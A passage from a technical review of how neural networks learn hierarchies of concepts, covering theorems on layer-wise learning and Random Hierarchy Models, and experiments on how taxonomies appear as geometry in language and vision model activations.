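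L₁ ⊆ L₂ ⊆ … ⊆ Lᵣ

where the last set contains all of them. Each label in L₁ is a simple function of the input, and each label in a later set is a simple function of the labels in the set before it. In the car example, L₁ contains the three parts and L₂ contains the parts and "car". A label f is "simple" if there is a polynomial p, of degree at most K and with coefficients of limited size, such that p(x)f(x) ≥ 1 for every input x. In other words, p always has the right sign and is never close to zero.

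The order of the sets reflects how hard the labels are to compute, which can differ from how general they are. "Animal" could come after "dog", "cat" and "bird", since it applies whenever one of them does. It could also come before them if fur and eyes are enough to recognise an animal. So the same labels can have more than one valid hierarchy.

Daniely's network is a residual network, in which each layer adds something to the list of numbers it receives:

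x → x + W₂σ(W₁x + b)

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function. W₁ and b are random and never change, and W₂ starts at zero, so an untrained layer passes its input on unchanged. A fixed matrix converts the last layer's numbers into one score per label. The algorithm trains one layer at a time, adjusting only that layer's W₂, and always trains it to predict all n labels. Each step amounts to fitting linear classifiers on random features, which gradient descent can do reliably.

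The first layer can learn the labels in L₁ because a linear combination of enough random features approximates any low-degree polynomial. The labels in L₂ are simple functions of the exact L₁ labels, which are +1 or −1. After one layer, though, the score for "wheel" may have the right sign and still be far from 1. The proof therefore uses further layers to move the scores closer to ±1 with the polynomial 1.5x − 0.5x³. Applying it repeatedly takes 0.5 to 0.69, then to 0.87 and 0.98. Once the scores for one level are close enough to ±1, the network can learn the next level.

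For a fixed degree K, the theorem guarantees that this works and that the numbers of examples, neurons and training steps needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm does not need information about which labels belong to which level. Earlier proofs for networks covered only functions that shallow circuits, whose depth grows logarithmically, can compute, whereas Daniely's theorem covers hierarchies deep enough to include the output of any circuit of polynomial size.

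But the guarantee is far from practical. If each label depends on three simpler ones and there are a million training examples, the theorem's formula gives about 10,000 layers for each level of the hierarchy. Daniely expects that much better bounds are possible.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires every training example to have all its positive labels. A photograph of a dog would need the labels "dog", "animal", "fur", "ear" and so on, whereas most datasets provide one label per example. Whether gradient training of a network still succeeds with one label is an open problem. The theorem also assumes that the hidden layers have exactly as many neurons as there are labels, that the final matrix is orthogonal (it rotates or reflects the space without stretching it), and that training proceeds layer by layer with an unusual loss function.

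The network learns to predict every intermediate label, but those labels were in its training data. The theorem therefore shows that a deep network can build on intermediate concepts that someone supplies, not that it would discover them itself.

### The brain-dump model

Daniely also gives an argument for why human labels might form such a hierarchy. It models a teacher's brain as a circuit with r levels of d binary variables, in which each variable depends on at most K variables one level down. The teacher recognises cars by a simple function of the top level. A learner that could see the whole circuit would have nothing left to learn, but one that sees only pictures labelled "car" or "not car" may be unable to learn the function, since the circuit could be computing something as hard as a cryptographic function.

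In the brain-dump model, the teacher is partly aware of the circuit and provides q extra labels at each level, such as "wheel" or "dark area". Each label is the majority of k randomly chosen variables at that level, some with their signs reversed. Daniely proves that if q is large enough compared with k²d log N, where N is the number of possible inputs, these labels almost certainly form a hierarchy that the network can learn.

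The proof recovers the teacher's variables from the labels. If a label is the majority of three variables, it agrees with each of them about 75% of the time, after allowing for reversed signs. One such label is only weak evidence about a particular variable, but averaging all the labels that involve the variable recovers it almost exactly. Since the average is a weighted sum, a linear probe on a network that represents the labels could read the teacher's variables, even though the teacher never named them.

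The model needs a lot of labels. With 100 variables per level, majorities of three and all input patterns possible, k²d log N is about 62,000, and the theorem requires more labels than that at every level. The labels must also be random. Real labels cluster around what people find useful to talk about, so some of the brain's variables might not affect any label, and averaging would not recover those variables.

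### Learning hidden levels from the final label alone

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a network can find the intermediate steps when nobody labels them. It introduces an artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model, in which a grammar generates each input from its label. Each label can expand into any of m different groups of s symbols, each of those symbols can expand into any of m groups of simpler symbols, and so on for L levels. For example, "car" might become "wheel, window" or "door, bumper", and "wheel" might then become "ring, hub" or "arc, spokes". Groups that come from the same symbol are synonyms. The rules are random, except that no group can come from two different symbols. The network is given only the bottom row of symbols and the label.

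A network could solve the task by working out which groups of symbols are synonyms, replacing each group with a single symbol, and repeating this one level up. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks needed about n_c·mᴸ examples, where n_c is the number of labels, m is the number of expansions for each symbol, and L is the number of levels. A grammar with three levels, groups of two, ten labels, ten symbols per level and ten expansions for each symbol generates 100 million different inputs, and a deep network should need only about 10,000 of them. Two-layer networks, tested on grammars with two levels, needed a number of examples proportional to the size of the whole dataset. Deep networks also failed to learn efficiently when trained in a way that left their internal features almost unchanged.

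Cagnetta and colleagues tested what the hidden layers represented by swapping groups for their synonyms and measuring how much each layer's activation changed, compared with the difference between two unrelated inputs. From the second layer onwards, the activations became insensitive to these swaps at about the number of training examples the network needed to learn the task. This is good evidence that the hidden layers represent something like "wheel" rather than "ring, hub".

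The experiment also suggests that deeper layers may lose concepts that people would recognise. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) points out that a network can solve such a task without keeping track of which synonym was present. Probes on language models often find information that the task does not require, so the loss may be incomplete in practice. A sensitive probe could also detect a small relative change in the activation.

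Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep network can learn these grammars from only the input and final label. They train one layer at a time, starting at the bottom, to predict the final label from a single group of symbols. A single group rarely determines the label, so the layer learns the probability of each label. Suppose that when "ring, hub" comes first, the label is "car" 60% of the time, "bus" 30% and "bicycle" 10%. The percentages must be exactly the same when "arc, spokes" comes first, because both groups are connected to the label only through the symbol "wheel". The layer therefore gives both groups nearly the same output, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the next layer can treat them as one symbol.

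The differences between symbols get smaller towards the bottom of the tree. With random rules, they are roughly m^(−L/2) at the lowest level, and detecting a difference of that size takes about mᴸ examples. This explains the number of examples that Cagnetta and colleagues measured, up to factors that grow more slowly.

The proof assumes that the researchers know the group size and build the network to match it, that every symbol has the same number of expansions, and that symbols that are not synonyms lead to measurably different label probabilities. Training is again layer by layer, but unlike Daniely's theorem, the proof needs no intermediate labels.

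The hidden layers learn a stand-in for the intermediate symbols. Ren and colleagues note that recovering the exact rules is impossible in general without seeing the intermediate levels. In the example, "wheel" corresponds to the pattern (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and no single neuron stands for it. The first neuron measures how strongly a group suggests a car. Someone who named that neuron from the examples that activate it most might call it "car", although the neuron's input covers only a small piece of the image.

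### Tree-structured targets with Gaussian inputs

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied inputs with no hierarchy. Each input is a list of d independent random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and only the function that produces the answer has levels. The function first computes fewer than d features, each a weighted sum of the d numbers. It then applies a polynomial to each feature, adds the results to get a single number h, and computes the answer from h. Deeper versions group the features into a tree, where each branch combines its own block of features.

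In one of their examples, the number of features is √d and the polynomial has degree 3. The table shows how the number of examples needed grows with d, and what that gives for d = 10,000, leaving out constants:

| Method | What it can learn | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method, which does not learn features | A quadratic approximation | d², or 100 million |
| Two-layer network | The features, and a cubic approximation of the answer | d^1.5, or 1 million |
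| Three-layer network | The features, h and the whole function | d^1.5, or 1 million |

The two-layer network would need about d³ examples, or a trillion, to improve on the cubic approximation. The three-layer network doesn't need that many because once it has found h, it only has to learn a function of one variable.

According to the theorem, each first-layer neuron responds to a random mixture of the true features after training. In the example with 10,000 inputs, a typical neuron would combine all 100 features, and no neuron would match a single one. In the second layer, each neuron's input is proportional to h, the higher variable. So the network recovers h, but recovers the lower variables only as a group.

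The full proof covers only three-layer networks with a special training schedule. For deeper trees, Dandi and colleagues prove that a network can learn the next variable if it has already recovered the previous level perfectly. In simulations, a three-layer network trained the ordinary way, with all layers at once, performed about as well as one trained layer by layer. Both started to pick up the true features at around d^1.5 examples.

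Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, tried to extend this to more complex lower features, using direct matrix calculations instead of gradient descent. They proved that the data contain a signal along the true features, and that knowing the first level is enough to estimate the second. Their experiments support the conjecture that their method finds the first level, but they have not proved it. Even if the conjecture is true, the method recovers the features only up to a rotation.

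### Hierarchies that are hard to learn

Hierarchical structure does not guarantee that a function is easy to learn. *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (Li and Mossel, 2025) shows that the output of a tree of functions on independent inputs becomes very sensitive to noise as the tree gets deeper, provided that none of the functions is close to linear.

Majorities of three are an example. If we redraw each cue in an input at random with a probability of 10%, the original and new cues have correlation 0.9. When two versions of the inputs to a majority have correlation ρ, the outputs have correlation 0.75ρ + 0.25ρ³. Applying this formula at each level gives a correlation between the original and new answers of 0.80 for the two-level car example and 0.17 for a tree with ten levels. In the ten-level tree, the answer stays the same only 58% of the time, although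 95% of the cues have not changed.

Noise sensitivity makes learning difficult because simple functions of the input are then little help in predicting the answer. For some classes of deep hierarchical functions, Li and Mossel prove that no algorithm relying on averages over the data can learn efficiently in the agnostic setting, where the labels need not fit any function in the class exactly. The limits they derive for a noisy form of gradient descent on fully connected networks are much stricter for parities than for majorities. The parity of three values is their product, so it is independent of any one or two of them. If "car" were the parity of its parts, detecting a wheel would not help predict whether there was a car, and the final label would give no information about any single part.

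This does not contradict the proof for Random Hierarchy Models, which assumes that intermediate symbols affect the label's probabilities. Ren and colleagues cite Li and Mossel's result to explain why a condition like this may be necessary. Daniely's theorem can cover parities because the intermediate labels make up for the missing correlation.

### A network can compute "wheel" without a wheel neuron

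Suppose now that a network has learned the hierarchy for "car" perfectly. A hidden layer holds the values of wheel, window and door, and the next layer adds them up and takes the sign. Replace the three neurons with mixtures:

u₁ = wheel + window

u₂ = window + door

u₃ = wheel + door

If the next layer now computes (u₁ + u₂ + u₃) / 2, the result equals wheel + window + door, so the network gives the same answer as before for every input. For a photograph with a wheel and a door but no visible window, the parts are (1, −1, 1) and the mixed neurons are (0, 0, 2). Both versions compute 1 and answer "car". But no neuron in the second version represents "wheel". For example, u₁ has the same value for a wheel without a window as for a window without a wheel.

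A linear probe still finds the wheel, because (u₁ − u₂ + u₃) / 2 = wheel. The same construction works for any invertible matrix M. The hidden layer holds Mh instead of h, and the next layer first multiplies by M⁻¹. As with rotating the residual stream, this usually works only if no ReLU comes between M and M⁻¹.

In Daniely's network, a final matrix converts the hidden numbers into label scores, so the hidden layers hold the scores multiplied by the inverse of that matrix. The theorem allows any orthogonal matrix. With the identity matrix, each neuron corresponds to one label, while with a random rotation, each neuron mixes all of them. A linear probe would succeed in both cases, but the theorem doesn't establish whether individual neurons are readable, because the network learns the same hierarchy equally well either way.

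Computing a hierarchy of concepts does not guarantee even that each concept is linearly readable. Suppose "wheel" and "window" each take the value +1 or −1, and the hidden layer stores "wheel" and the product wheel × window. Multiplying the two stored values recovers "window", since wheel × wheel = 1, so a later layer with a nonlinear step can still use it. But a linear probe can read "window" correctly for at most three of the four combinations of wheel and window.

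Without labelled examples of wheels, we cannot tell from the network's outputs which set of directions is the "true" one, because h and Mh are equivalent. A method therefore needs a further assumption, such as sparsity.

### From the theorems to real networks

Some of Daniely's claims go beyond the proofs. Daniely suggests that learnable hierarchies could eventually become a basis for understanding deep learning, and that large models succeed partly because people have filled the internet with text and captioned images that provide labels at every level of difficulty. Daniely also claims that the functions people can compute are probably hierarchical and therefore learnable. These hypotheses are plausible, but the brain-dump theorem supports them only for a teacher who gives random majorities, and a web page does not list everything that is true of its contents.

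A larger gap is that the theorems show when a network can learn a hierarchy, but a real network may have easier ways to predict the label. In a Random Hierarchy Model, the label generates every symbol in the input. Photographs also contain context, such as a road, that is good evidence for a car without being part of it. A network trained only on the final label could rely on the road and learn less about wheels. Daniely's training procedure keeps the network from skipping the intermediate concepts by requiring it to predict them, which ordinary training does not do.

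Daniely proposes testing whether real data with enough labels has a hierarchical structure, and suggests that an explicit hierarchy could serve as an interpretation of the trained model. To use it that way, researchers would also need to show that the model computes its answers through those labels, since the same labels can fit several hierarchies.

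## How taxonomies of concepts appear in activations

If a network reflects a taxonomy, its vectors for "owl", "bird" and "animal" should be related in a way that matches the taxonomy. One proposal specifies this relation exactly, and measurements on several models roughly agree with it. Researchers disagree about why the pattern appears and whether models use it.

### A child as its parent plus a refinement

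*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) starts from how a concept vector should affect a model's output. Adding the "animal" vector to a language model's last activation should make the next word more likely to be about an animal, without making birds more likely relative to fish. Otherwise, the vector would stand for a mixture of "animal" and "bird". Likewise, turning "bird" into "fish" should leave the amount of "animal" unchanged.

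At the last layer, this demand has a simple geometric form. The model has a vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. It scores each token by the product ℓ · g(y), where ℓ is the last activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of the odds between "owl" and "trout" is therefore

ℓ · (g(owl) − g(trout))

Adding an "animal" vector a to ℓ changes the log-odds of "owl" over "trout" by a · (g(owl) − g(trout)). For the odds to stay the same, "owl" and "trout" must have the same projection onto a. The same argument applies to every pair of animal words and every pair of other words. All animal words therefore share a projection onto a, and so do all other words, whose projection we can set to zero by choosing a suitable origin.

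The vector for "bird" minus the vector for "animal" is the direction that turns other animals into birds. This is a contrast among animals, so adding "animal" must not affect it, which means that the two are at right angles:

v(bird) = v(animal) + refinement, where v(animal) · refinement = 0

In a two-dimensional example, "animal" is at (1, 0), "bird" at (1, 1) and "fish" at (1, −1). Words for birds and fish lie at the same points as their concepts, and words such as "table" lie at (0, 0). Getting from "animal" to "bird" means adding (0, 1), and getting to "fish" means adding (0, −1), both at right angles to "animal". Adding (0, −2) changes "bird" to "fish" and leaves the projection onto "animal" at 1. The "bird" vector also detects bird words, since its dot product is 2 with them and 0 with fish words and "table". If bird words were at (2, 1) instead, adding "animal" would favour them over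 fish words, raising their scores by 2 and those of fish words by only 1.

At every level of the tree, a concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement. "Animal" adds a refinement to "organism", "bird" adds another to "animal", and all of these parts are at right angles to one another. Two concepts share every part down to their lowest common ancestor, so concepts that are close in the tree should have similar vectors.

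### The WordNet test on Gemma

To test this, Park and colleagues took 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, from Google's first Gemma generation. A concept's words include those for everything below it in the hierarchy, so "dog" counts towards both "mammal" and "animal". They estimated each concept's vector with linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the concept's words lie close together but far from the average word.

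Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on how one measures angles, and the model's behaviour does not settle this. Stretching the unembeddings and reversing the change in the activations leaves the outputs the same, just as mixing the "wheel" and "window" neurons did. Park and colleagues chose whitening, which stretches the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

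Here γ(y) is the unembedding that the model stores. Some of the same researchers had earlier argued for a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are at right angles. Centring the unembeddings without whitening them did not produce the predicted right angles between parents and refinements. The whitening step also works only at the last layer, and how to measure angles in the inner layers is an open question.

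With whitening, the vectors generalise to new words. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words. Their theory predicts a projection of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out 30% had projections near 1, and random words were near 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0. The similarities between concept vectors followed the distances in WordNet, and shuffling removed the similarity between siblings such as "mammal" and "bird". The results for Llama 3 8B were much the same.

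They also added the difference between the vectors for two parent concepts to the activation. They then calculated the change in log odds between words for the two parents, and between words for two concepts under one of those parents.

| Direction added | Change between the parents' words | Pair below one parent | Change between that pair's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
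| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

The averages in the last column are close to zero, but individual word pairs vary. For mammals and reptiles the standard deviation is 1.2, and a change of that size multiplies the odds by more than three. The test also provides little evidence beyond the geometry, because at the last layer the change in log odds is the dot product of the added direction and the difference between two unembeddings, whatever the prompt. Park and colleagues estimated the added directions from all of each concept's words, including those in the table, so the test used no held-out words.

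### How much of the right angle is arithmetic

Across the WordNet nouns, the cosine between a parent's vector and its child's refinement was close to 0, as predicted. But random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions also have cosines near 0. As a control, Park and colleagues replaced the parent with a random concept, and the cosine was far from 0.

This control is easy to pass. Suppose v and p are the vectors of two unrelated concepts, with equal length and at right angles. Subtracting p from v adds a component opposite to p, so the cosine between v − p and p is −0.71. A value near 0 means that v already contains p.

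A child's vector can contain its parent's merely because the two concepts share words. Suppose the words' vectors are unrelated, so that all are at right angles and have the same squared length d. A child concept has n words, its parent has those n and others, N in total, and each concept's vector is the average of its words. Then

child · parent = d/N = parent · parent

and so parent · (child − parent) = 0. The meaning of the words makes no difference. In an example from Park and colleagues' appendix, the child contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Their own control showed the effect, since shuffled unembeddings gave cosines close to 0 too.

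They therefore drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that the parent's sample lacked some of the child's words. The cosine then moved to about −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed near 0 with the real ones. With the real unembeddings, if "dog" is missing from the sample for "animal", the other animal words are similar enough to make up for it. This difference is the study's best evidence that the right angle reflects meaning.

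*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, applied the same code to categories that should not have this geometry. Words for joy and sadness, which are opposites, were also at right angles. So were categories of about a hundred randomly chosen objects, and animal categories in an untrained unembedding matrix.

The critique explains this with six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, where whitening makes all their vectors perpendicular to one another. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is also a "lant", a kind of blegg. The "blegg" vector is the average of a, b and c. Subtracting it from a gives the refinement from "blegg" to "lant", (2a − b − c)/3, whose dot product with the "blegg" vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The critique sums the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives a nonzero product, but Park and colleagues' definition requires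 the average. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can make its token vectors only approximately perpendicular.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes the original results in its abstract as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". This criticism is fair for right angles estimated from all of a concept's words, but it does not explain the results on held-out words or separate samples, because shuffled unembeddings fail both tests. The vectors of words in a WordNet category do have something in common, and the right angle alone adds little to that finding.

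### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar geometry without assuming that the model has any use for it. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. If Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of two words and Pᵢⱼ is how often they appear together, their association is

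Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The co-occurrence measure is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet.

Word2vec, a 2013 method that assigns each word a vector based on the words around it, in effect builds its vectors from the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by M scales every number by the same factor, the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue determines how much the word vectors vary along that pattern.

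Consider a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". The curve that Nava and Wyart fitted for this example is 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps. This gives:

| Steps apart | Example | Association |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.97 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.57 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.17 |
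| 3 | bird, plant | 0.05 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.01 |

One pattern assigns +1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to the other words. Multiplying the matrix by this pattern gives "bird" a new value of 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80 and "fish" a value of −1.80. Every other word is equally far from both, so the contributions from "bird" and "fish" cancel and its value stays at 0. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.80, and so is the one that contrasts "flower" with "tree".

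Another pattern is positive for "plant" and the words below it, negative for "animal" and the words below it, and zero for "organism". In this pattern, "bird" has the same sign as "animal" and "fish", with which it is associated, so they reinforce one another. With suitable weights, the pattern has an eigenvalue of about 2.7. A pattern with the same sign for all seven words has the largest eigenvalue, about 3.5, because it gets the most reinforcement. After the direction that all the words share, the vectors therefore vary most between plants and animals, and next between birds and fish and between flowers and trees.

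Nava and Wyart study full binary trees of words in which the association between two words depends only on their distance in the tree. They prove that the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each one either depends only on a word's depth or contrasts the two branches below a single word. They also prove that if association is positive and falls with distance, the strongest eigenvector has the same sign everywhere, and the strongest contrast in a taller subtree is at least as strong as the strongest in a shorter one. The eigenvectors therefore split the tree from coarse to fine.

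The bird–fish and flower–tree contrasts have equal eigenvalues, so any rotation of the two fits just as well, and a single measured direction may mix them. Nava and Wyart therefore compared whole sets of leading eigenvectors. For each top word that could head a 15-word tree, they sampled up to 5,000 such trees. In both word2vec and the unembeddings of Gemma-2B, the leading eigenvectors overlapped with the predicted ones much more than they did after shuffling the words. The Gemma result held with and without whitening.

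They also built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park and colleagues' test to them, using separate 70% samples. The cosines between parents and refinements were again close to 0, and shuffled parents gave very different values. The angles between parents and refinements were only approximately right angles, even though these vectors contained no noise.

Co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce the pattern, which weakens the case that the pattern exists because it is useful. Nava and Wyart go further and write that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their experiments do not rule out function as a driver, because the theory covers word2vec, and for Gemma they have shown only that the vectors look similar, not how training produced them. One could test the cause by training a language model on text in which taxonomy and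 co-occurrence conflict.

### Concept trees in vision models

Some image models learn without any text, so word co-occurrence cannot explain their similarities to language models. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 25 vision models and 19 language models. They represented each ImageNet category by the average activation over its members and took the parent-child relations from WordNet. On average, a child's vector had a cosine of 0.72 with its parent's. The difference between the two vectors was at about right angles to the parent's vector, and the differences for sibling categories had a cosine of about −0.30 with each other. The same relations appeared at every layer.

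Here too, averaging can create much of the pattern. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's, the refinements (each child's vector minus the parent's) add up to zero. Their dot products with the parent then average zero, whatever the activations are. The refinements must also point away from one another on average. If k children have refinements of equal length, the average cosine between those refinements is −1/(k − 1), or −0.33 for four children.

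The comparison between models is harder to explain this way. Shang and colleagues rotated the activations of one model to match those of another, fitting the rotation on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. After rotation, the direction from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models, and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. In a similar test on individual images and captions, networks with random weights scored near zero. Trained models thus arrange concepts in similar ways, but this is true of concepts in general, not only of parents and children in a hierarchy.

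*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) looks for ImageNet's category tree in DINOv2. It reports that SAEs trained on the model's activations reveal the tree's relations, and that the class token, an extra position that summarises the image, contains more information about the categories from layer to layer. But because related animals also look alike, a match with the tree does not show whether a latent that is active on owls and hawks represents "bird of prey" or only a hooked beak.

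### Closeness without inclusion in mathematics

The relation "is a kind of" has a direction, since an owl is a kind of bird but not the reverse. Association between words does not, because "owl" appears near "bird" exactly as often as "bird" appears near "owl". In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) tested whether concept vectors capture this direction. The test used mathematical concepts because their definitions settle which concept includes which. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field.

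The study covers 201 concepts: 101 structures such as groups and metric spaces, 35 proof techniques, 24 constructions, 18 specific objects such as the integers, 14 properties and nine theorems. For each concept, Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts that used it. The model was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. A concept's vector is the average activation at the last token of its texts, minus the average over all concepts. Gangloff computed these vectors for four language models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and built a second set from how often words and word pairs occur in each text.

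If the vectors captured inclusion, texts about fields would score high on the "ring" vector. Gangloff measured this as a ratio, where 1 means they score as high as texts about rings and 0 means they score the same as an average text. The right angles described by Park and colleagues would require a ratio of 1 for every ancestor. The ratio averaged between 0.72 and 0.85 for a concept's parent and between 0.52 and 0.59 for an ancestor two steps up, and it kept falling with distance. It also fell with distance for pairs of concepts where neither includes the other. To separate inclusion from closeness, Gangloff compared ancestors with concepts of this kind at the same distance, using 97 structures and 520 structure-ancestor pairs.

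| Test | Guessing | Concept vectors | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate a concept's texts from all others (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.98 |
| Rank an ancestor above an unrelated concept at the same distance | 0.5 | 0.49–0.55 | 0.50 |
| Score higher from a concept to its ancestor than in reverse | 0.5 | 0.54–0.59 | 0.47 |

The vectors reflect how close two concepts are, but not which one includes the other. The confidence intervals for both tests of inclusion contain 0.5, but they are wide (0.43 to 0.66 for ranking ancestors in one of the 7B models), so the vectors could still capture a little about which concept includes the other. Word statistics reproduce the ratios' fall with distance. When Gangloff removed the part of the ratios that word statistics explain, the remainder no longer fell with distance.

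Concept vectors also did not combine like definitions. Requiring inverses turns a monoid into a group and a ring into a division ring, but steps that add the same requirement moved the vectors in largely unrelated directions. The average cosine between such steps was only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.17 for word statistics.

Gangloff then applied Park and colleagues' estimator, with whitening, to 32 structures and 120 ancestor pairs in two of the models. The theory predicts a cosine of 0 between the parent's vector and the child's refinement (the child's vector minus the parent's). The measured cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for unrelated concepts. For vectors of equal length, −0.67 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.1 between parent and child, so the child's vector has little component along its parent's.

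The WordNet result could still hold despite this failure, because Park and colleagues used single words at the last layer, while Gangloff used whole texts in the middle layers. Also, "dog" counts towards both "mammal" and "animal" in WordNet, whereas each mathematical concept has its own texts. The failure shows at least that we cannot assume the right angles for concepts that take a whole text to express.

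### The model represents what the vectors miss

A probe can predict from a model's activations whether an object belongs to a structure. Gangloff trained one on 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c" to predict which were true, and tested it on structures absent from its training data. The hardest cases were near misses, where the object belongs to the parent structure but not to the one in the statement. For instance, the group of permutations of three objects is a group but not an abelian one, because the order of multiplication matters. The probe distinguished near misses from true memberships with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the 7B model and 0.98 in the 32B model. A probe trained on word counts reached 0.20 on new structures.

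The probe detects whether a statement about an object and a structure is true, which is a slightly different relation from one structure including another. Still, it captures a distinction that the concept vectors get backwards. Texts about the permutation group score higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers, although the integers are abelian and the permutation group is not. Gangloff's explanation is that the permutation group is the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it tend to discuss the property. The vectors measure what a text is about, and they give "the integers are not a field" about the same score as "the integers are a field".

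The problem comes partly from how researchers build the vectors. Gangloff read the activation at the object's name in questions such as "Is x a c?", then took the average activation for objects that are a c and subtracted the average for objects that are not. The resulting direction separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 on questions about new objects, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the ordinary concept vector. But on longer texts about the objects, it got at most two right out of six close comparisons, such as the integers against the permutation group.

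Steering with the mathematical vectors had little effect. Gangloff took 12 pairs of parent and child concepts and added the parent's vector while the model continued a text about the child. In the 7B model, this worked only at strengths between 0.36 and 0.55 times the length of a typical activation. Within that range, the parent's name rose from 0.51 to about 0.7 occurrences per 100 words, but another language model that compared the texts did not rate the steered ones as more about the parent. Stronger steering made the output incoherent.

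On unrelated prompts, such as how many seconds there are in a week, steering never made the model name the concept, but it moved the text's projection onto the concept vector by 0.21 standard deviations. Inserting one real sentence about the concept moved the projection by only 0.15 standard deviations, yet the judging model detected that sentence and not the steering. A projection onto the vector can therefore rise without any visible change in content.

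A likely reason is that the vectors are almost at right angles to the directions that make the model write the concepts' names. The average cosine between the two was 0.01 to 0.03 for mathematical concepts, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for emotions, whose vectors steer models well.

### Linear maps from child to parent

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, avoid averaging texts and approximate the model's own step from a child to its parent. In the prompt "Tokyo is part of", they take the activation s at "Tokyo" in an earlier layer and the activation o at the answer, "Japan", in a later one. They fit a linear map

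o ≈ Ws + b

by measuring how small changes in s affect o and averaging over many examples. Running the map backwards turns each parent's activation into a direction in the space of the children. They call the method linear hierarchical encoding.

The study covers four models from the Llama and Qwen families and five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Not all of these are taxonomies. Tokyo, for example, is part of Japan, not a kind of Japan. Sakata and colleagues kept only the relations that a model already answered correctly, then trained the maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

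Accuracy is how often the child's activation has its largest product with the correct parent's direction. For the causal test, they subtracted the true parent's direction, added another parent's, and checked whether the model now considered the new parent more likely. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Accuracy | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's activations | 40% | 16% |
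| Linear classifier | 55% | 35% |
| Linear hierarchical encoding | 75% | 56% |

Edits using random directions of the same length succeeded 0.14% of the time, so the effect depends on the direction. With shuffled parent labels, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models, so the maps do more than distinguish general concepts from specific ones.

Edits could not always change a parent concept that was readable from the activations. For organisms, the domain closest to a biological taxonomy, parents in Qwen3 14B could be read with 80% accuracy, but only 12% of edits succeeded, compared with 53% of edits in Llama 3.1 8B. A map trained on one domain could often read parents in another, but edits based on it usually failed. Models therefore do not seem to have a single "kind of" direction that works for every domain.

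Sakata and colleagues also checked whether changing a direct parent changes the higher ancestors. After they edited the Israeli city of Tiberias to be part of Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also rated Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. When they replaced a country with another in the same region, the country changed in 42% of cases, and the region and continent stayed the same in 85%. When an edit should have changed all three, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%.

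The edits succeeded more often for the continent than for the country, so the change in continent cannot simply result from the change in country. The direction for "part of Morocco" probably contains a component for Africa, which may often take effect when the rest does not. Such an overlap fits the idea that a child's vector contains its parent's. But these directions come from a different method, and Sakata and colleagues did not test whether the rest of the child's vector is orthogonal to the parent's.

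### Which claims survive

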